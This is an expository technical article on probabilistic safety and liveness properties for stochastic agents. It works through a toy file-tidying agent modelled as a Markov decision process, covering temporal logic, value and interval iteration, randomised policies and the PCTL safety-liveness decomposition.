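# Probabilistic and quantitative safety and liveness for stochastic agents

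## Stochastic agents, their traces, and the ordinary meaning of safety and liveness

In computer science, a safety property requires that something bad never happens while a system runs, such as a program dividing by zero. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the program halting. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the two terms for programs whose parts run at the same time, where a proof of correctness has to establish both types of property. Lamport took the words from Petri nets, a diagram notation for concurrent systems, but later remarked that their formal meanings there are very different.

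The classical theory asks whether every possible run of a system meets the requirement. This standard is often too strict for a stochastic agent, meaning one whose choices, or whose environment's responses, are random. For example, a robot's wheels may slip on a wet floor, and a software agent built on a large language model may respond to the same request with different actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies in this area and points out that a language-model agent generates its plan stochastically and that the plan can have irreversible effects, such as a misconfigured deployment or an unauthorized payment. Requirements on such agents hold with some probability, or to some degree, so they have to be stated with numbers, and someone then has to prove those numbers or judge a proof of them.

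### The file agent

A toy agent with three states can illustrate the definitions. The agent is a program that tidies a shared folder. It starts in state W (working) and may reach either D (the job is done) or F (it has erased a file without permission). D and F are final, so the agent stays in whichever it reaches first. At each step in W, it takes one of three actions.

| Action in W | Probability of moving to D | Probability of moving to F | Probability of staying in W |
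|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| quick | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On any single step, "quick" is five times as likely as "careful" to finish the job and twenty times as likely to erase the wrong file.

### What a finite part of a run can settle

One run of the agent produces a trace, an infinite sequence of observations. For the file agent, the observations are the letters of the states, so a run that finishes on its second step has the trace W W D D D… This follows the convention in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) that a run that has ended repeats its final state forever. Dantas and colleagues treat a plan as a finite sequence, which suits the log of a completed task. The infinite convention also covers the run that never finishes, W W W…, which matters a good deal for liveness.

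A prefix is a finite initial part of a trace, such as W W D. In this literature, a property is the set of traces that meet a requirement.

Once the agent has produced W W F, the property "F never happens" is violated, whatever follows. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call such a sequence a bad prefix, meaning a finite sequence that no infinite continuation can turn into a trace with the property. A safety property is then a property whose every violating trace has a bad prefix. A tool that finds a violation can therefore show the user a finite error trace.

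A liveness requirement, by contrast, has no bad prefixes. Whatever the agent has done so far, some continuation satisfies the requirement. "D eventually happens" is an example, because even after a thousand W's the job could still get done on the next step.

W F is not a bad prefix for "D eventually happens", even though F is final and the agent can never reach D after it. The definition covers all sequences of letters, including W F D D D…, which the file agent cannot produce. The classification therefore depends only on the requirement, and the agent's transitions matter only when checking whether this particular agent meets it.

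*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) explains the distinction with an imaginary monitor that reads a trace one observation at a time and tracks which verdicts remain possible. The monitor can rule out "true" after finitely many observations on every trace that violates a safety property, but it can never rule out "true" on any trace for a liveness property.

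A co-safety property is the negation of a safety property, so every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, one that guarantees satisfaction whatever comes next. "D eventually happens" is a co-safety property because a trace satisfies it as soon as D occurs, as in W W D. It is also a liveness property. Other liveness properties have no good prefixes. Boker and colleagues give the example of requiring that a grant eventually follow every request. An observer can never declare success, since one more request may arrive and go unanswered. As Alpern and Schneider note, the "bad thing" in a safety property must happen at an identifiable point, whereas the "good thing" in a liveness property may consist of infinitely many events spread over the run.

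### Temporal operators, and splitting a requirement in two

Temporal logic is a notation for requirements of this sort. Four of its operators matter most. For conditions a and b on single states:

- "always a" holds on a trace if a is true at every position;
- "eventually a" holds if a is true at some position;
- "a until b" holds if b is true at some position and a is true at every earlier one;
- "a weak until b" holds if "a until b" holds or a is true forever.

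Textbooks often abbreviate the four operators as G, F, U and W. Because F and W also name states of the file agent, it is safer to spell the operators out, or to write □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", as *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) does. The definition of "until" also varies a little. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) requires a to still be true at the moment b becomes true. Under that definition, "working until done" would be false of every trace of the file agent, because the agent is never in W and D at once. "Not F until D" has the same truth value under both definitions.

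That last requirement, a finished job with no forbidden deletion on the way, is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property, "not F weak until D", rules out the deletion before completion, and the liveness property, "eventually D", rules out working forever. The requirement as a whole is not a safety property, because the trace W W W… violates it even though every prefix of that trace could still continue to D. It is not a liveness property either, because W F is a bad prefix.

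Alpern and Schneider proved that the same holds in general: every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their 1986 report *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* gives a constructive version. It starts from a deterministic Büchi automaton (a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences) for the original requirement and builds one automaton for each part. The split is useful because the parts need different proofs. The safety part needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. The liveness part needs a well-foundedness argument, which typically exhibits a quantity that cannot decrease forever. Katoen and colleagues proved a counterpart of the theorem for requirements that contain probabilities.

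### From a policy to a probability

The table does not determine how likely the file agent is to reach F, because we have not yet specified which action the agent takes.

The table describes a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the definition Ohlmann and colleagues use, an MDP has a set of states, one of them initial, and a nonempty set of available actions for each state. Each action in each state has a probability distribution over next states. The definition also includes labels that record which basic facts are true in a state, and rewards, which the file agent does not need. D and F fit the definition because each has one action, which returns the agent to the same state with probability 1.

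A policy is a rule that maps the history so far to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. It is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state. Always choosing "careful" is a memoryless policy, but choosing "quick" on the first step and "careful" from then on is not. Choosing between the two with a fair coin toss at each step is memoryless and randomized.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as the policy. An encoder prepares the model's input, a parser turns its reply into an action, and the program Storm checks the result against a probabilistic specification. The method requires the language model to give the same output for the same prompt, so the only randomness comes from the environment.

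Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a system whose next state comes from a distribution that depends only on the current state. For a memoryless policy, the chain has the same states as the MDP. For a policy with memory, Ohlmann and colleagues use whole histories as the states, so that the current state contains everything the policy may depend on.

Only the chain has probabilities of traces. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states that a probability space cannot be defined on the MDP by itself. The probability space on the chain is built from the cylinder sets of prefixes. The cylinder set of a prefix is the set of all infinite traces that start with it, and its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along the prefix. Under "always careful", the traces that begin W W D have total probability 0.899 × 0.10 = 0.0899. If the record also includes actions, the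 product includes the probability that the policy picks each action. Under the coin-tossing policy, the sequence "W, quick, W, careful, D" has probability 0.5 × 0.48 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.012.

By a standard theorem, which Katoen and colleagues recall, exactly one probability measure agrees with these products and extends them to all sets built from cylinder sets by complements and countable unions. The traces that violate a safety property always form such a set. A trace violates the property exactly when it has a bad prefix, and a chain with countably many states has only countably many finite prefixes, so the violating traces are a countable union of cylinder sets. The probability that the agent ever violates a given safety property is therefore well defined under every policy.

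### How often the file agent fails

Under "always careful", the agent first enters F on step k if it stays in W for k − 1 steps and then moves to F. The probability of that is 0.899^(k−1) × 0.001. The cases for different k exclude one another, so their probabilities add up:

0.001 × (1 + 0.899 + 0.899² + …) = 0.001 / (1 − 0.899) = 0.001 / 0.101 ≈ 0.0099.

The chance of a forbidden deletion is 0.99% per run. A faster way to calculate this probability, x, is to look one step ahead. To reach F, the agent must either move there at once or stay in W and face the same probability again, so x = 0.001 + 0.899x, which has the same solution. The expected number t of steps to a final state satisfies t = 1 + 0.899t, so t = 1/0.101 ≈ 9.90.

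The figure of 0.001 in the table is the risk of a single step, so it understates the risk of a run. The agent takes the careful action about ten times before it stops, which makes the risk of a run about ten times as high.

Under "always quick", the same equations give a 0.02/0.52 ≈ 3.85% probability of reaching F and an average of 1/0.52 ≈ 1.92 steps. The agent finishes in about a fifth of the time but is nearly four times as likely to reach F. The coin-tossing policy moves to D with probability 0.30 and to F with probability 0.0105 on each step, so it reaches F in 0.0105/0.3105 ≈ 3.38% of runs. This is closer to the "always quick" figure than to the other policy's because most coin-tossing runs end on a quick step.

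Dartmouth's *Absorbing Markov Chains* (2005) shows how to do the calculation for larger chains using matrices. Q contains the probabilities of moving among the non-final states, and R contains the probabilities of moving from those to the final ones. The matrix N = (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, gives the expected number of visits to each non-final state. Each row of N sums to the expected number of steps before the chain reaches a final state, and the product NR gives the probabilities of ending in each final state. For "always careful", Q is the single number 0.899 and N is 1/0.101. For "always wait", Q is 1, so I − Q is 0 and has no inverse, because the waiting agent never reaches a final state.

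Judged in the classical way, on every trace, "F never happens" fails under both working policies, because always-careful and always-quick can each produce W F F F…. Always-wait satisfies the requirement but never does the job. *ProbGuard* (2025), a framework for monitoring language-model agents while they run, starts from a requirement of the same form, that the system never reaches a state which a domain expert has labelled unsafe. It then uses a Markov chain learned beforehand to compute the probability of satisfying that requirement. For the file agent in W, the probability that F never happens is 99.01% under always-careful and 96.15% under always-quick. Whether either policy meets the requirement depends on how much violation the requirement allows: none on any trace, none except on traces of total probability 0, or some stated amount above that.

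## Choosing between certain, almost-sure, positive and bounded probability

A requirement can hold for a Markov chain at four strengths. It holds certainly if every possible trace satisfies it, meaning every trace in which each step has a probability above 0. It holds almost surely if the satisfying traces have total probability 1. It holds with positive probability if that total is above 0, and with bounded probability if the total is at least a stated number.

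The table shows which of the policies always-wait, always-careful and always-quick meet three requirements on the file agent, with 0.98 as the stated number.

| Requirement | Every trace | Probability 1 | Probability above 0 | Probability at least 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F never happens | wait | wait | wait, careful, quick | wait, careful |
| D or F eventually happens | none | careful, quick | careful, quick | careful, quick |
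| D eventually happens | none | none | careful, quick | careful |

In the first row, "every trace" and "probability 1" give the same answer, as they do for every safety property in a Markov chain with countably many states. Any violating trace the chain can produce has a bad prefix, whose probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so the probability of a violation is above 0. A safety property with probability 1 therefore holds on every trace.

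The argument holds only for countable chains. For example, an agent that draws a real number uniformly between 0 and 1, and fails only if the number is exactly 0.5, can fail but does so with probability 0.

The two columns differ in the second row because a trace can violate a liveness property without having a bad prefix. Always-careful can produce W W W…, but it stays in W for n steps with probability 0.899ⁿ. This approaches 0 as n grows, so the infinite trace has probability 0.

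### What speaks for each strength

Certain satisfaction does not depend on any probabilities, so it holds even if an adversary picks the outcome of every random step. It is usually too strict for liveness, since a trace of probability 0 is enough to make always-careful fail.

Almost-sure satisfaction ignores such traces, so it serves the same purpose as a fairness assumption in systems without probabilities. However, it doesn't limit how long an agent can take. An agent that stops with probability one in a billion at each step stops almost surely, but it takes a billion steps on average.

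Positive probability is a poor guarantee, because an agent that erased a file in 99% of its runs would still satisfy "F never happens" with positive probability. Checking for positive probability is more useful for finding dead ends. If the probability of ever reaching D from some state is 0, as it is from F, the agent cannot recover from that state.

Only the numerical bound separates always-careful from always-quick. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical engineering case, which is whether the probability that a router's queue overflows within a given number of clock cycles is below 10⁻⁵. The drawback of a numerical bound is that checking it requires accurate transition probabilities. If the careful action led to F with probability 0.003 instead of 0.001, and stayed in W correspondingly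 less often, the probability that a run reaches F would be 0.003/0.103 ≈ 2.9%. Always-careful would then drop out of the last column for "F never happens", and the other columns would not change.

### Some policy or every policy

In an MDP the probabilities depend on the policy, so we must also choose whether the requirement has to hold for some policy or for every policy. One policy is enough if the designer controls the agent's actions. If somebody else picks the actions, or nobody knows yet how the agent will pick them, the requirement has to hold for every policy.

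*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the requirement must hold under every policy. Computers in a ring pass tokens to a random neighbour and merge tokens that meet. The policy is the order in which the computers act, which the protocol's designer does not control. Under every order, the ring almost surely ends up with a single token. A broken ring in which one computer never passes its token on also meets this requirement, so meeting it does not establish that the token keeps circulating.

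A bound that holds for every policy must hold for the worst one, so showing that F has probability at most 2% under every policy requires computing the maximum probability of F. Showing that some policy meets this bound requires the minimum. For a goal such as D, the maximum and minimum swap roles, so showing a probability of at least 98% under every policy requires the minimum. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, note that safety needs no separate calculation, since the maximum probability of avoiding F is 1 minus the minimum probability of reaching it.

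For the file agent, the probability of F ranges from 0 (always-wait) to 3.85% (always-quick), and the probability of D ranges from 0 to 99.01% (always-careful). The 2% bound therefore holds for some policies and fails for others. Knowing that some policy meets the bound is not very informative, because always-wait meets it.

We can also require progress, but then a single policy has to meet both requirements. Ohlmann and colleagues point out that model checking, which automatically checks a system against a formula, often allows a different policy for each probability in the formula, whereas a controller has to satisfy them all with one policy. Suppose we want F to have probability at most 0.5% and D at least 99%. Always-wait meets the first requirement and always-careful meets the second. No policy meets both, because neither working action is more than 100 times as likely to reach D as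 F, so a 99% chance of D means at least a 0.99% chance of F.

### Deciding probability 0 and 1 by graph search

In a finite MDP, whether a state can be reached with positive probability, or with probability 1, depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

Positive probability is the easy case because some policy reaches the target with positive probability exactly when the graph of possible transitions contains a path to it. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) use this test first in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* to discard states with no path to a target.

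A simple search can determine whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1. It deletes every state with no path to the target, then every action that might lead to a deleted state, and repeats until nothing changes. From each remaining state, the agent can keep heading for the target without risking a state that has no path to it, so it reaches the target almost surely. For the target D, the search first deletes F, then "careful" and "quick", since both can lead to F. W is left with only "wait", so it has no path to D and is deleted too. No policy reaches D with probability 1, which agrees with the table.

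A guarantee for every policy depends on whether the agent can stay away from the target forever. An agent can stay forever in an end component, which is a set of states, with some of their actions, such that none of those actions can leave the set and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. The state W with the action "wait" is an end component, but W with "careful" is not, because "careful" can lead out of W.

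A standard theorem states that, under any policy, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. This is because an action with a positive chance of leaving a set of states will almost surely leave it if the agent keeps taking that action. So every policy reaches the target almost surely unless the agent can first reach an end component that does not contain the target. W and "wait" form such an end component for the file agent, so "D or F eventually happens" fails for some of its policies. If "wait" is removed, the property holds almost surely for all of them.

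Haddad and Monmege describe a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the largest end components. It deletes every action that may leave the current set of states, splits the set into parts whose states can all reach one another, and repeats this on each part.

The same search handles more complicated temporal formulas. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) explains how to combine the MDP with an automaton that tracks progress through the formula, and then search the combined system for end components. This takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formula. According to Etessami and colleagues, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) showed that doubly exponential time is necessary in the worst case.

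All this relies on the MDP being finite. For example, an agent on the whole numbers might start at 1 and move up or down by one at each step. It reaches 0 with probability 1 if the two moves are equally likely, but not if moving up is more likely, even though the graph is the same.

### Computing the probability itself

A bound such as 2% needs actual numbers. Let x be the maximum probability of reaching F from W. The best action for reaching F determines x, so

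x = max(0.001 + 0.899x, 0.02 + 0.48x, x),

with one term for each of "careful", "quick" and "wait". Linear programming turns this into a search for the smallest x that is at least as large as each term. "Careful" gives x ≥ 0.0099, "quick" gives x ≥ 0.0385, and "wait" gives nothing, so x ≈ 0.0385. A larger MDP has one unknown per state and one inequality per action in each state.

Linear programming is exact and takes polynomial time, but Haddad and Monmege say that it does not seem to scale to large systems. Tools mostly use value iteration instead, which starts with x = 0 and repeatedly substitutes the current value into the right-hand side. Here this gives 0.02, 0.0296, 0.0342 and so on. The nth value is the maximum probability of reaching F within n steps, so the values approach 0.0385 from below.

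Programs usually stop iterating once the value changes by no more than a small threshold, but if the agent moves slowly, the change may be small while the error is still large. Under always-careful, the first round raises x from 0 to 0.001. A program with a threshold of 0.001 would stop there and report about a tenth of the true risk of 0.0099. On this chain, the remaining error is always about 8.9 times the last change. If the agent stayed in W with probability 0.9999, the error would be 9,999 times the last change.

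This error is dangerous for a safety bound because value iteration from below can underestimate the risk of F but never overestimate it.

Model checkers have made large errors of this sort. Haddad and Monmege ran PRISM on a symmetric chain in which the agent starts midway between two final states and reaches each with probability 1/2. With a threshold of 0.001, PRISM reported convergence and a probability of about 0.001. Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, tried a 41-state version, where the correct answer was again 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.19, and another tool, MRMC, returned 0.

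These chains were designed to cause errors, but Baier and colleagues also found inaccurate results on standard benchmarks. Tightening the threshold does not reliably fix this. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports that PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 for a true value of 0.75 with a threshold of one in a million. A threshold one hundred times smaller gave 0.7497, still without any guarantee of accuracy.

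Haddad and Monmege's interval iteration runs the calculation twice, once starting from 0 and once from 1. The true value always lies between the two results, so the program can stop when they are close enough. Under always-careful, the gap after n rounds is 0.899ⁿ. After 44 rounds the interval is about 0.0098 to 0.0190, so the policy meets the 2% bound. Under always-quick, two rounds starting from 0 already give a lower bound of 0.0296, so that policy exceeds 2%.

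The method has to find the end components first. In the equation for x above, the "wait" term is x itself, so every number from 0.0385 up to 1 is a solution, and an iteration that starts from 1 stays at 1. Haddad and Monmege therefore merge each such end component into a single state and keep only the actions that can leave it. For the file agent, this only removes "wait", which leaves the equation with one solution.

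Running the calculation from both sides can be slow. Quatmann and Katoen needed roughly 300,000 rounds on their small example. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) proposes running ordinary value iteration, guessing an upper bound from the result and then proving the guess. A proof can take much less computation than a search, because any x between 0 and 1 that satisfies the inequalities of the linear program is an upper bound. For always-careful, trying 0.02 itself gives 0.001 + 0.899 × 0.02 = 0.01898. This is below 0.02, so we know without any iteration that the risk is at most 2%.

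A sound algorithm can still have a faulty proof or a faulty implementation. Kohlen and colleagues mention that the published pseudocode for one sound method has an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models. They wrote a version of interval iteration with a machine-checked correctness proof that covers floating-point rounding, and report that it is about as fast as existing tools.

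### When a policy has to be random

Haddad and Monmege prove that a policy can maximise or minimise the probability of reaching one target without randomness or memory, by always taking the same action in the same state. Model checkers can output such a policy together with the probability, and *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to extract it.

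This changes when there are two requirements. Suppose the file agent must stop almost surely, the risk of F must be at most 2%, and we want the fewest expected steps. The only deterministic memoryless policies that stop are always-careful and always-quick. Always-quick exceeds the limit with a risk of 3.85%, so we have to use always-careful, which takes 9.90 expected steps.

But always-careful uses only about half of the permitted risk. The agent can instead toss a biased coin at the start, then follow always-quick with probability q and always-careful otherwise. The risk is then 0.0099 + 0.02856q, which reaches 2% at q ≈ 0.354. At that value, the expected number of steps falls to 9.90 − 7.98 × 0.354 ≈ 7.08. Each additional percentage point of risk reduces the expected number of steps by about 2.8.

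To show that no policy does better, we can use the kind of linear program that Etessami and colleagues use for several targets. Its unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action, which we call c for "careful" and k for "quick". We can leave out "wait" because it only adds steps. The agent leaves W exactly once, so 0.101c + 0.52k = 1. The risk bound is 0.001c + 0.02k ≤ 0.02. The smallest possible expected number of steps, c + k, is 7.08, with c = 6.4 and k = 0.68.

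The solution also gives a memoryless policy that chooses "quick" with probability 0.68/7.08 ≈ 0.096 at every step in W. This policy has the same risk and expected number of steps as the single toss. Etessami and colleagues prove that memoryless randomised policies can achieve whatever any policy can, for any number of targets, provided the agent stays in a target once it arrives.

The two policies differ once a run is under way. After the single toss, about 35% of runs are committed to always-quick and have a 3.85% risk, so the 2% bound holds only before the toss. That seems to me a serious objection if the bound is meant to protect the owner of each folder.

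 Under the memoryless policy, the remaining risk is 2% whenever the agent is still in W.

Memory can sometimes replace randomness. If the agent takes the careful action for ten steps and the quick one after that, its risk is 1.97% and it needs 7.15 steps on average, almost as few as with the coin. This works because the agent acts repeatedly and can count its steps. Etessami and colleagues give an example with a single decision, where counting doesn't help. One action reaches target A with probability 0.6 and never reaches target B, a second reaches only B, with probability 0.8, and a third reaches each with probability 0.5. Suppose the agent must reach A with probability at least 0.55 and B with probability at least 0.25. No single action achieves this, but choosing between the first and third actions with a fair coin does.

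Some requirements need both randomness and memory. In another example from Etessami and colleagues, the agent can keep returning to one place or leave it for good and stay at another, and each place must have a positive probability of being visited infinitely often. A memoryless policy with any fixed positive chance of leaving will almost surely leave eventually, and a deterministic policy visits only one of the two places infinitely often. The agent has to choose between them at random on its first visit and keep to that choice.

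## Classifying a probability requirement as safety or liveness

The requirement "F has probability at most 2%" is true or false of a whole Markov chain, not of a single trace, so the definition of safety by bad prefixes does not apply to it directly. Katoen and colleagues therefore replace traces with probabilistic trees. A chain's tree has the initial state at its root, and each node branches into the possible next states, with the transition probabilities on the branches. Under always-careful, the root W branches into D (0.10), F (0.001) and another W (0.899), which branches in the same way, and so on forever. Every chain has one such tree, and a property is a set of trees.

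A finite-depth tree stops after some number of steps. It takes the place of the finite prefix in the two definitions:

- A property is safe if every tree that violates it has a finite-depth part that no continuation can repair.
- A property is live if every finite-depth tree has a continuation that satisfies it.

As with traces, the continuation may use any labels and probabilities, including ones that the agent in question cannot produce.

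Probability requirements are usually written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A PCTL formula compares the probability of a temporal event with a bound, as in "a until b, with probability at most 0.5". This comparison is a condition on states, so it can appear inside a larger formula.

The requirement "a until b, with probability at most 0.5" is a safety property. In any tree that violates it, "a until b" has a probability above 0.5. The probability that "a until b" is fulfilled within n steps rises towards that total as n grows, so it exceeds 0.5 at some finite depth, and nothing that happens later can lower it.

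"Eventually b, with probability at least 0.5" is live, because we can extend any finite-depth tree to satisfy it by putting a b-state after each leaf.

The requirement "a until b, with probability at least 0.5" is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It is not a liveness property because a tree that starts in a state with neither a nor b has no continuation that satisfies it. It is not a safety property because a tree where a always holds and b never does violates it, even though at every depth the tree could still be continued to satisfy it by making b hold in the next state.

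### Why "below" and "at most" differ

Changing "at most 0.5" to "below 0.5" makes the safe requirement neither safe nor live. Suppose a chain in state a moves to b with probability 0.4, to c with probability 0.4, and otherwise stays in a. The probability of reaching b is 0.4 within one step, 0.48 within two and 0.496 within three, and the total is exactly 0.5, which violates "below 0.5". The requirement is not safe because the probability is still under 0.5 at every finite depth, and a continuation that sends all remaining runs to c would keep it there. It is not live either, because a tree that starts in b satisfies "a until b" with probability 1, whatever the continuation.

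The same thing happens with the file agent. Under always-careful, the probability of F is exactly 1/101, so "at most 1/101" holds and "below 1/101" fails, but no finite part of the tree shows the failure. Someone who wants the risk to be below 2% can avoid the problem by requiring at most 1.99%, which is a safety property and slightly stronger.

"Always a, with probability above 0" has a hidden strict bound, because it means that the probability of ever leaving a is below 1. It is also neither safe nor live. Always-careful violates "always W, with probability above 0" because it leaves W almost surely. But after n steps it is still in W with probability 0.899ⁿ, and a continuation could keep it there, so no finite number of steps establishes the violation, and the requirement is not safe.

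### Splitting a requirement with a probability in it

The closure of a property P contains every tree whose finite-depth parts can each be extended to a tree in P. It is the strongest safety property that P implies. Katoen and colleagues prove that every P is the conjunction of its closure and the liveness property containing all trees that are in P or outside the closure.

This second property is live because every finite-depth tree has a continuation in it. If the tree has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in the second property. If it has none, all its continuations are outside the closure of P, so they are in the second property. The conjunction of the two properties is P because P is contained in its closure.

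A few rules give the closure of unnested PCTL formulas without strict bounds. In these rules, a and b are conditions on a single state, some state can satisfy b, and "next a" means that a holds at the next step.

| Requirement | Closure |
|---|---|
| a until b, probability at least q | a weak until b, probability at least q |
| a weak until b, probability at least q | the same |
| a until b, probability at most q | the same |
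| a weak until b, probability at most q | a until b, probability at most q |
| next a, probability at least or at most q | the same |
| one requirement or another | the closure of one or the closure of the other |

The first rule holds because a run still in *a* at some finite depth could reach *b* on the next step. A run that will stay in *a* forever therefore can't be counted as a failure at that depth.

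The table has no rule for "and" because the closure of a conjunction can differ from the conjunction of the closures. For example, "W until D, with probability 1" and "W until F, with probability 1" contradict each other, so the closure of their conjunction is empty. But always-wait satisfies both closures, since it stays in W forever.

The decomposition algorithm works around this. It first rewrites the formula as a conjunction of requirements that contain no further "and" between probability statements. For each requirement, it takes the closure as the safety part and "the requirement, or not its closure" as the live part. It then joins all the safety parts with "and", and all the live parts likewise. The closure rules barely lengthen a formula, but the first step can make it exponentially longer. The resulting safety part is not always the strongest possible, as the contradictory pair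 shows.

The last step of the paper's proof relies on a lemma that the conjunction of two live properties is live if some tree satisfies both. This is false in general. For example, "the run starts in D, or almost surely ends up in W forever" is live, and so is the same property with F in place of W, but their conjunction requires the run to start in D, so it is not live. The algorithm is still correct under the conditions above. We can continue any finite-depth tree with a sequence that goes through every possible label, which settles every pending "until". "Until" and "weak until" then have the same probability, each requirement agrees with its closure, and all the live parts hold at once.

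### The file agent's requirement in two parts

The requirement "not F until D, with probability at least 0.99" has a safety part and a liveness part. By the first rule, the safety part is "not F weak until D, with probability at least 0.99", which means that the probability of reaching F before D is at most 0.01. The liveness part is "not F until D has probability at least 0.99, or F comes before D with probability above 0.01".

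| Policy | Probability of "not F until D" | Probability of F before D | Safety part | Live part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always-wait | 0 | 0 | holds | fails |
| always-careful | 0.9901 | 0.0099 | holds | holds |
| always-quick | 0.9615 | 0.0385 | fails | holds |

Always-wait meets the safety part because it never erases a file, but it fails the live part because it never finishes. In the last row, always-quick meets the live part only because it breaks the safety part. A live part obtained in this way is therefore no use as a separate measure of progress.

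The more natural second part, "eventually D, with probability at least 0.99", does not work in general. A trace satisfies "not F until D" exactly when it satisfies both "not F weak until D" and "eventually D", but the same split fails for probabilities because the two parts can fail on different runs. Suppose F were not final, and an agent went straight to D in 98% of runs, passed through F on the way to D in 1%, and stayed in W forever in the remaining 1%. Both parts would have probability 0.99, but "not F until D" would have only 0.98. The natural split does work for the actual file agent, since no run can get from F to D.

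### Formulas that are safe or live by their form

A requirement can be recognized as a safety property from its form alone if it is written in safe PCTL. Formulas in safe PCTL start from conditions on single states. Safe formulas can be combined with "and" and "or", and with "next" and "weak until" when these are required to hold with probability at least q. "Until" with probability at most q is also allowed if the negations of both its parts are safe. Katoen and colleagues prove that every such formula is safe, and that every safety property expressible in PCTL without strict bounds has an equivalent formula of this form.

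They leave out strict bounds because PCTL sometimes cannot express the closure. The closure of "a until b, with probability above 0.5" contains the chain described earlier, which approaches 0.5 over infinitely many steps. The closure excludes a chain that moves from a to b or c with probability 0.5 each, because that chain's probability is fixed at 0.5 after one step. Without "next", no PCTL formula can distinguish these two chains, and with "next" it would take an infinitely long formula.

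Liveness is harder to classify than safety. The paper gives two fragments of PCTL: a smaller one that contains only live formulas but misses some, and a larger one that covers every live property but also contains formulas that are not live. They differ on formulas of the form "x until y, with probability at least q", where x and y may themselves contain probabilities. The smaller fragment requires y to be live, while the larger one accepts the formula if either x or y is live.

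Neither rule is right. If x is "a will almost surely still come", which is live, and y is the plain condition b, which is not, then "x until y, with probability 1" is live, because we can continue any finite-depth tree with states where a and b both hold. But the formula is not live if x is "W and F will each almost surely come", which is also live, and y is "D will almost surely hold forever". A tree that starts in W can satisfy this formula only by passing from a state where x holds to one where D almost surely holds forever. The earlier state has just one label, so W or F must still come after it, and x therefore rules out any chance of D holding forever.

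Deciding such cases requires determining whether a formula has any model, which is the satisfiability problem. In 2014 this problem was open for PCTL. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) shows that no algorithm can solve it, whether or not the model has to be finite. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic are Highly Undecidable* (2025) notes that the problem is decidable for qualitative PCTL, which only compares probabilities with 0 and 1.

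No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary PCTL formula is live. For any formula x, "eventually x, with probability above 0" is live exactly when x has a model, so a test for liveness would also be a test for satisfiability, which is undecidable. This does not rule out a fragment in which every formula is live and every live property has an equivalent formula, but nobody has found one.

### What a test can refute

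Katoen and colleagues also prove that a property is safe exactly when every chain that violates it has a finite-depth counterexample, and live exactly when no violating chain has one.

For instance, always-careful violates "F has probability at most 0.5%". The probability of F is 0.467% within six steps and 0.520% within seven, so the tree of depth seven is a counterexample. We can also write it as a set of seven finite runs, W F, W W F and so on, whose probabilities add up to 0.520%. The most likely of them has a probability of only 0.1%. (Finding the smallest such set is a problem of its own.)

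The evidence against a bound strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore a set of runs together with their probabilities. Occasionally the set contains only one run. Under always-quick, W F alone has probability 2%, which breaks a 1% bound. Even then, a tester who observes that run cannot read its probability off a log, so one observed bad run is enough to show a violation only when the bound is 0.

Repeated tests provide statistical evidence instead. If the probability of F were exactly 2%, which the bound permits, 100 independent runs would include at least one deletion 87% of the time. One deletion in 100 runs is therefore hardly evidence against the bound.

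Knowing the exact probability of every run up to some depth is not enough to refute the requirement "eventually D, with probability at least 0.99". As with the single prefix W F, we also need to know the agent's transitions to conclude that runs that have reached F can never reach D.

All of this concerns Markov chains, and Katoen and colleagues leave the extension to MDPs for future work. We therefore have to fix the file agent's policy first. If the policy changes between runs, the tester's samples come from several trees.

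### Other definitions of safe and live

Other authors draw the line elsewhere, mostly because they want the classes for a different purpose.

*Safety and Liveness in Branching Time* (Manolios and Trefler, 2001) classifies requirements on trees without probabilities. It separates universal safety, such as "every path always satisfies a", from existential safety, such as "some path always satisfies a". Existential safety uses a different closure, which also considers trees with only some of their branches cut off. The nearest probabilistic counterpart of "some path always satisfies a" is "always a, with probability above 0", which is neither safe nor live under the definitions above. The two requirements are not equivalent, because Always-careful has a path that stays in W forever, but that path has probability 0. According to Katoen and colleagues, their classification of qualitative formulas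 would match Manolios and Trefler's if they used the closure for existential safety.

*Comparative Branching-Time Semantics for Markov Chains* (Baier, Katoen and colleagues, 2005) uses safe and live fragments of PCTL to compare Markov chains. One chain simulates another if it can match each of the other's steps with at least the same probability. The live fragment contains every requirement of the form "a until b, with probability at least q", so it includes "not F until D, with probability at least 0.99". It also contains conditions on the first state alone, which no continuation can make true if the first state fails them. "Live" therefore doesn't mean here that the good outcome always remains possible.

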